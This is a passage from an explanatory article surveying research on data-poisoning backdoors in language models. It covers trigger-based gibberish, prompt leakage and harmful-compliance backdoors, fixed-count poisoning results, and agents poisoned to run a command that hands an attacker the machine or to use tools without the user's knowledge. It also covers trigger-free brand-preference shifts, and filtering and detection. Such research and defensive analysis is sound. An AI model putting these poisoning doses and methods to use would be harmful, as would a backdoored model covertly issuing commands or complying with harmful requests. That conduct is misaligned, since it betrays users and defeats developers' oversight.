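Random noise may not help. A model can learn what a misspelt "brake" in a cycling forum means because it still appears next to "cable" and "pads", but a random string has no correct version to learn. Forum posts and chat messages with real mistakes would be more useful, though perplexity filters tend to penalise them. Mohri's shuffled pages fall in between. A model trained on them might be better at reading a question with its words out of order, but the team tested its models only on normal text.

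The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could train one model on a corpus and another on a copy with the spelling corrected, then give both the same misspelt questions.

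## Poisoning experiments: when a small amount of bad text is aimed

Mohri and colleagues describe pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to junk. Part of the reason is that a model can keep noise separate from clean text, which also makes deliberate poisoning possible. Random noise gives the model almost nothing to learn because each string is different, but an attacker can pair one rare cue, the trigger, with the same kind of response every time.

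Models learn many harmless facts in much the same way. If a few hundred pages in a huge corpus mention a small village, and all of them mention its bicycle factory, a large model may well learn to connect the two. The rest of the corpus does little to weaken the connection because it never mentions the village. A backdoor is the same kind of association, except that somebody planted it and used a cue that ordinary users are unlikely to type.

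Untargeted damage behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with and without corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here *ε* is the share of the training data that is poisoned, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it trains. Under standard smoothness assumptions, *a* would be 2, because a small share of poison moves the model's parameters a distance proportional to *ε*, and near a minimum the loss rises in proportion to the square of that distance. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry a lot of information. Whatever the exponent, this kind of damage shrinks towards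 zero as the poisoned share does. Backdoors can work even at shares so small that the damage to the model's performance on clean text would be undetectable.

### The first pretraining experiments

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to poison pretraining data and test whether the effect outlasted the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on only clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers.

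The researchers tried to plant four behaviours in separate models. Three needed a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to affect every user. The model would favour one product over another or get a factual comparison wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer.

The gibberish backdoor worked best. After both stages of clean training, some models answered every triggered prompt with gibberish, defined as text with a perplexity above 100 under a separate model. Without the trigger, their answers were indistinguishable from those of clean models. The private-prompt backdoor and the false preferences also persisted. The harmful-request backdoor didn't make the finished chatbots measurably less safe, although its trigger often made them incoherent.

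A 0.1% share is a lot of text, amounting to 100 million tokens in this experiment and 15 billion in a corpus the size of FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues defend the figure by citing an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of their training data. Their argument is weaker for newer corpora such as Dolma 3, which consist almost entirely of web pages. But the gibberish backdoor also worked at 0.001%. It was not clearly effective at 0.0001%.

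### A fixed number of documents

If an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of a corpus, bigger corpora are safer, because the attacker has to supply more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used the gibberish backdoor to test whether the percentage matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for every setting, 72 in all.

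To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The increase exceeded 200 with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100, regardless of model size.

The strength of the effect varied more across models than the paper's title suggests. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that 250 documents produced a jump of about 240 in the smallest model and more than 400 in the others. With 500 documents, the jumps were much closer in size.

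The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how much a fixed number of poisoned documents differs from a fixed percentage of the training data. The last row is an extrapolation far beyond anything the team trained.

| Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | about 70 |
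| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 1,550 |
| 15 trillion tokens (the size of FineWeb) | 0.000003% | about 89,000 |

In the experiment, an attack that barely worked on the smallest model needed no more documents to work on the largest. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned training data, it would have needed about 22 times as many.

One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents each time, so extra clean text seems to have little effect even when the model's size stays the same. They also tested a different backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German.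 When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

These results are also closer to the earlier ones than they appear from the headline figures. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.001% (a million tokens) worked, but 0.0001% (100,000 tokens) didn't. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 420,000 tokens worked and 168,000 didn't. The threshold could therefore lie between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens in both experiments, though the first team tested finished chatbots and the second tested models straight after pretraining.

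Anthropic describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Gibberish is easy to teach because the model only has to produce incoherent text. The experiments were also limited in how much clean text they used. Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but the team tested twice that ratio only in its two smallest models.

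### How far the fixed count generalises

Several teams have since looked for the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is much cheaper to study. Most found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but the number itself varied widely:

- Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages and needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.
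- *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of around 50 for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.
- *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data.

The threshold was 750 documents in one experiment and 50 in another, so "about 250 documents" describes only one behaviour in one setup.

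The proportion of poisoned examples sometimes matters too. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) kept a fine-tuning set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned fraction. The backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned. It disappeared when all of them were poisoned, presumably because the model needs ordinary examples to learn to produce the behaviour only when the trigger is present. Pretraining data rarely lacks ordinary examples, since nearly all of the text is clean.

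Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1% of the data, and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command that gives an attacker control of the machine. All training after pretraining used data without poison.

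The backdoor survived it. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts, the middle model on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. The other kind worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

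In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the command appears in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure is fair because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and an attacker has to succeed only once. That is reasonable, but the 92.7% figure is not the chance of an attack each time the trigger appears, since an agent could reach it while issuing the command only about 8% of the time.

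They also tried much smaller doses with the weaker trigger. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or roughly half a million tokens, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That dose is slightly more poisoned text than Souly's team used to make a 13-billion-parameter model reliably produce gibberish. The tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that harder behaviours require more poisoned text.

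All three of Hu's models were trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so dilution does not explain the increase with model size. The larger models either learned the association better or kept more of it through later training.

### Shifting a preference

A marketer or propagandist wants to affect everyone who asks about a subject, so a secret trigger is of no use to them. Graf and colleagues tested poison that works without a trigger alongside their simulation of web comments. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, adding short passages that favoured one of two rivals, such as the carmaker Citroën over Renault. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to two statements that were identical except for the swapped names. A score of 50% would mean no preference, and the unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%.

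In the largest model, poison making up 0.1% of tokens raised the score from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning on clean data, its score differed from a clean model's by only 2.6 points.

The team reports the poison as a percentage, but its results before tuning are more consistent when compared by the total amount of poison. The table converts some of the percentages to amounts, using the roughly 40 training tokens per parameter that each model received.

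| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

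The first two rows have similar amounts of poison and similar shifts, even though the shares differ by a factor of ten. The same is true of the fourth and fifth rows. This independently supports the idea that the amount matters more than the share, here for a behaviour without a trigger. The shift levels off at around 20 points, so the extra poison in the last row added almost nothing.

The pattern changed after tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift from the highest dose, and the largest kept 14%. In the largest model, a hundredfold increase in poison hardly changed the remaining shift. Differences of two or three points are also hard to interpret because the experiment covered only three pairs of rivals.

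The poison was probably more repetitive than a real campaign's would be. Each experiment used only 40 short passages, so at the highest dose each passage must have appeared thousands of times in the largest model's training data. The test measures which statement the model assigns a higher probability, so a shift of 19 points doesn't mean that the model would recommend Citroën to 19 more users in every hundred.

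### What later training removes

Training on clean text can remove a planted behaviour or leave it almost untouched. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but with only three cases to compare, they drew no conclusion about why.

A more direct treatment worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a chatbot to respond well to bad requests. The success rate fell almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew that the planted behaviour was answering in German, and the treatment targeted that behaviour directly.

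Other results fit the same explanation. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The backdoor made models comply with requests they should refuse, and the DPO data trained them to refuse such requests. Standard safety training also overwrote the harmful-request backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' study. But the gibberish backdoor survived because ordinary chatbot training doesn't teach models how to respond to a meaningless trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the malicious command remained almost as frequent after DPO on safety examples, probably because those examples didn't involve running commands.

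So later training seems to work best against behaviours it happens to address. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, which offers some protection against poison that would undo those refusals. But they can't write corrective examples for a behaviour they don't know about.

This may also help explain why the preferences faded. A brand preference has no trigger to keep it apart from ordinary questions, so general training in how to answer people can change it. That explanation doesn't easily fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that false preferences persisted through similar training. The disagreement may come from the setup, since their models were larger, with up to 7 billion parameters, and they tested 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones instead of three pairs of rivals.

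### From documents in a corpus to pages on the web

The researchers in these experiments put the poisoned text straight into the training data, after the stage at which a developer would have filtered it, so their counts are not the number of web pages an attacker would need. A real attacker would have to start with more pages, and how many more depends on the fraction that survives filtering.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to insert comments on 100,000 to a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. They take the figure of 250 from Souly's team and combine it with their own estimate that an inserted comment would reach the corpus from 0.13% of crawled pages, allowing for a somewhat lower rate. But the 0.13% estimate is for short, fluent comments, while the 250 documents were mostly gibberish and far longer. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments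 would plant a backdoor, or that the long documents would reach the corpus at the same rate.

Filters should tend to remove long stretches of gibberish, as they do other random noise, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter may detect their version. But many pipelines have no such filter, and in the comparison of three published attacks described earlier, poisoning a document made little difference to its chance of getting through filtering. Rewriting pages before training is a stronger defence against gibberish, but it preserves most claims written in fluent text.

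Fluent claims are harder to filter because nothing about their form is wrong. A planted passage that praises Citroën looks like any other opinion about cars. Graf and colleagues compared passages laid out as conversations with passages in plain prose, which are less conspicuous. Before tuning, the plain prose was nearly as effective as the conversations, with a shift of 18.2 points in the largest model. Only the plain prose lost its effect after tuning, when the shift was −0.3 points.

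Inconspicuous poison doesn't always fade. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing, and the behaviour they planted lasted through every later stage. Whether poison lasts probably depends less on how natural the text looks than on whether the planted behaviour has a trigger, which their backdoor had and Graf's preference lacked.

If poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, a filter's success depends on how many the attacker can produce. A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents would leave 25 out of 250, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The same filter would leave 250 out of 2,500, so an attacker who can produce pages cheaply could make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need to catch almost everything. That holds against a well-resourced attacker, but a less thorough filter still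 raises the attacker's costs, and crawling and deduplication raise them further.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. But the developer has to know what to look for. Poisoned models in several of these studies matched clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect them.

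Some backdoors do leave signs. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, that is used to score detection methods on whether they recover the planted trigger. Some of its models gave unusual results on tests of truthfulness, and some became easier to manipulate in general. *SilentCall* reports that a backdoor is easy to catch when poisoned examples outnumber ordinary ones, because the model then misbehaves even without the trigger. Poisoned web text would almost never reach that proportion.

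Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers also test their own pipelines by planting harmless backdoors at several doses and checking which remain after training. Tests by the largest developers would answer the main open question about scale, since only they can afford to run the experiment on the largest models. For agents, Hu and colleagues trust checking actions more than cleaning data. A malicious command has to run before it can do harm, whatever triggered it, so a system can restrict what an agent may run or ask a person to approve risky steps.

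There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a released model with a backdoor that someone planted through web pages. The closest evidence concerns datasets. Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA research centre found crawler-trap text in FineWeb but did not show that it changed any model. Deliberate attempts may also be uncommon. Only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang's team identified in Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over AI involved data poisoning, and far more involved disguising images.

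The 250-document result also provides little evidence about Poison Fountain, whose faulty code contains many different errors with no common trigger. The harm from such errors is closer to untargeted damage, which depends on their share of the data. Outsiders would find a planted backdoor much harder to notice, since they would have to enter the right trigger by chance, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists.
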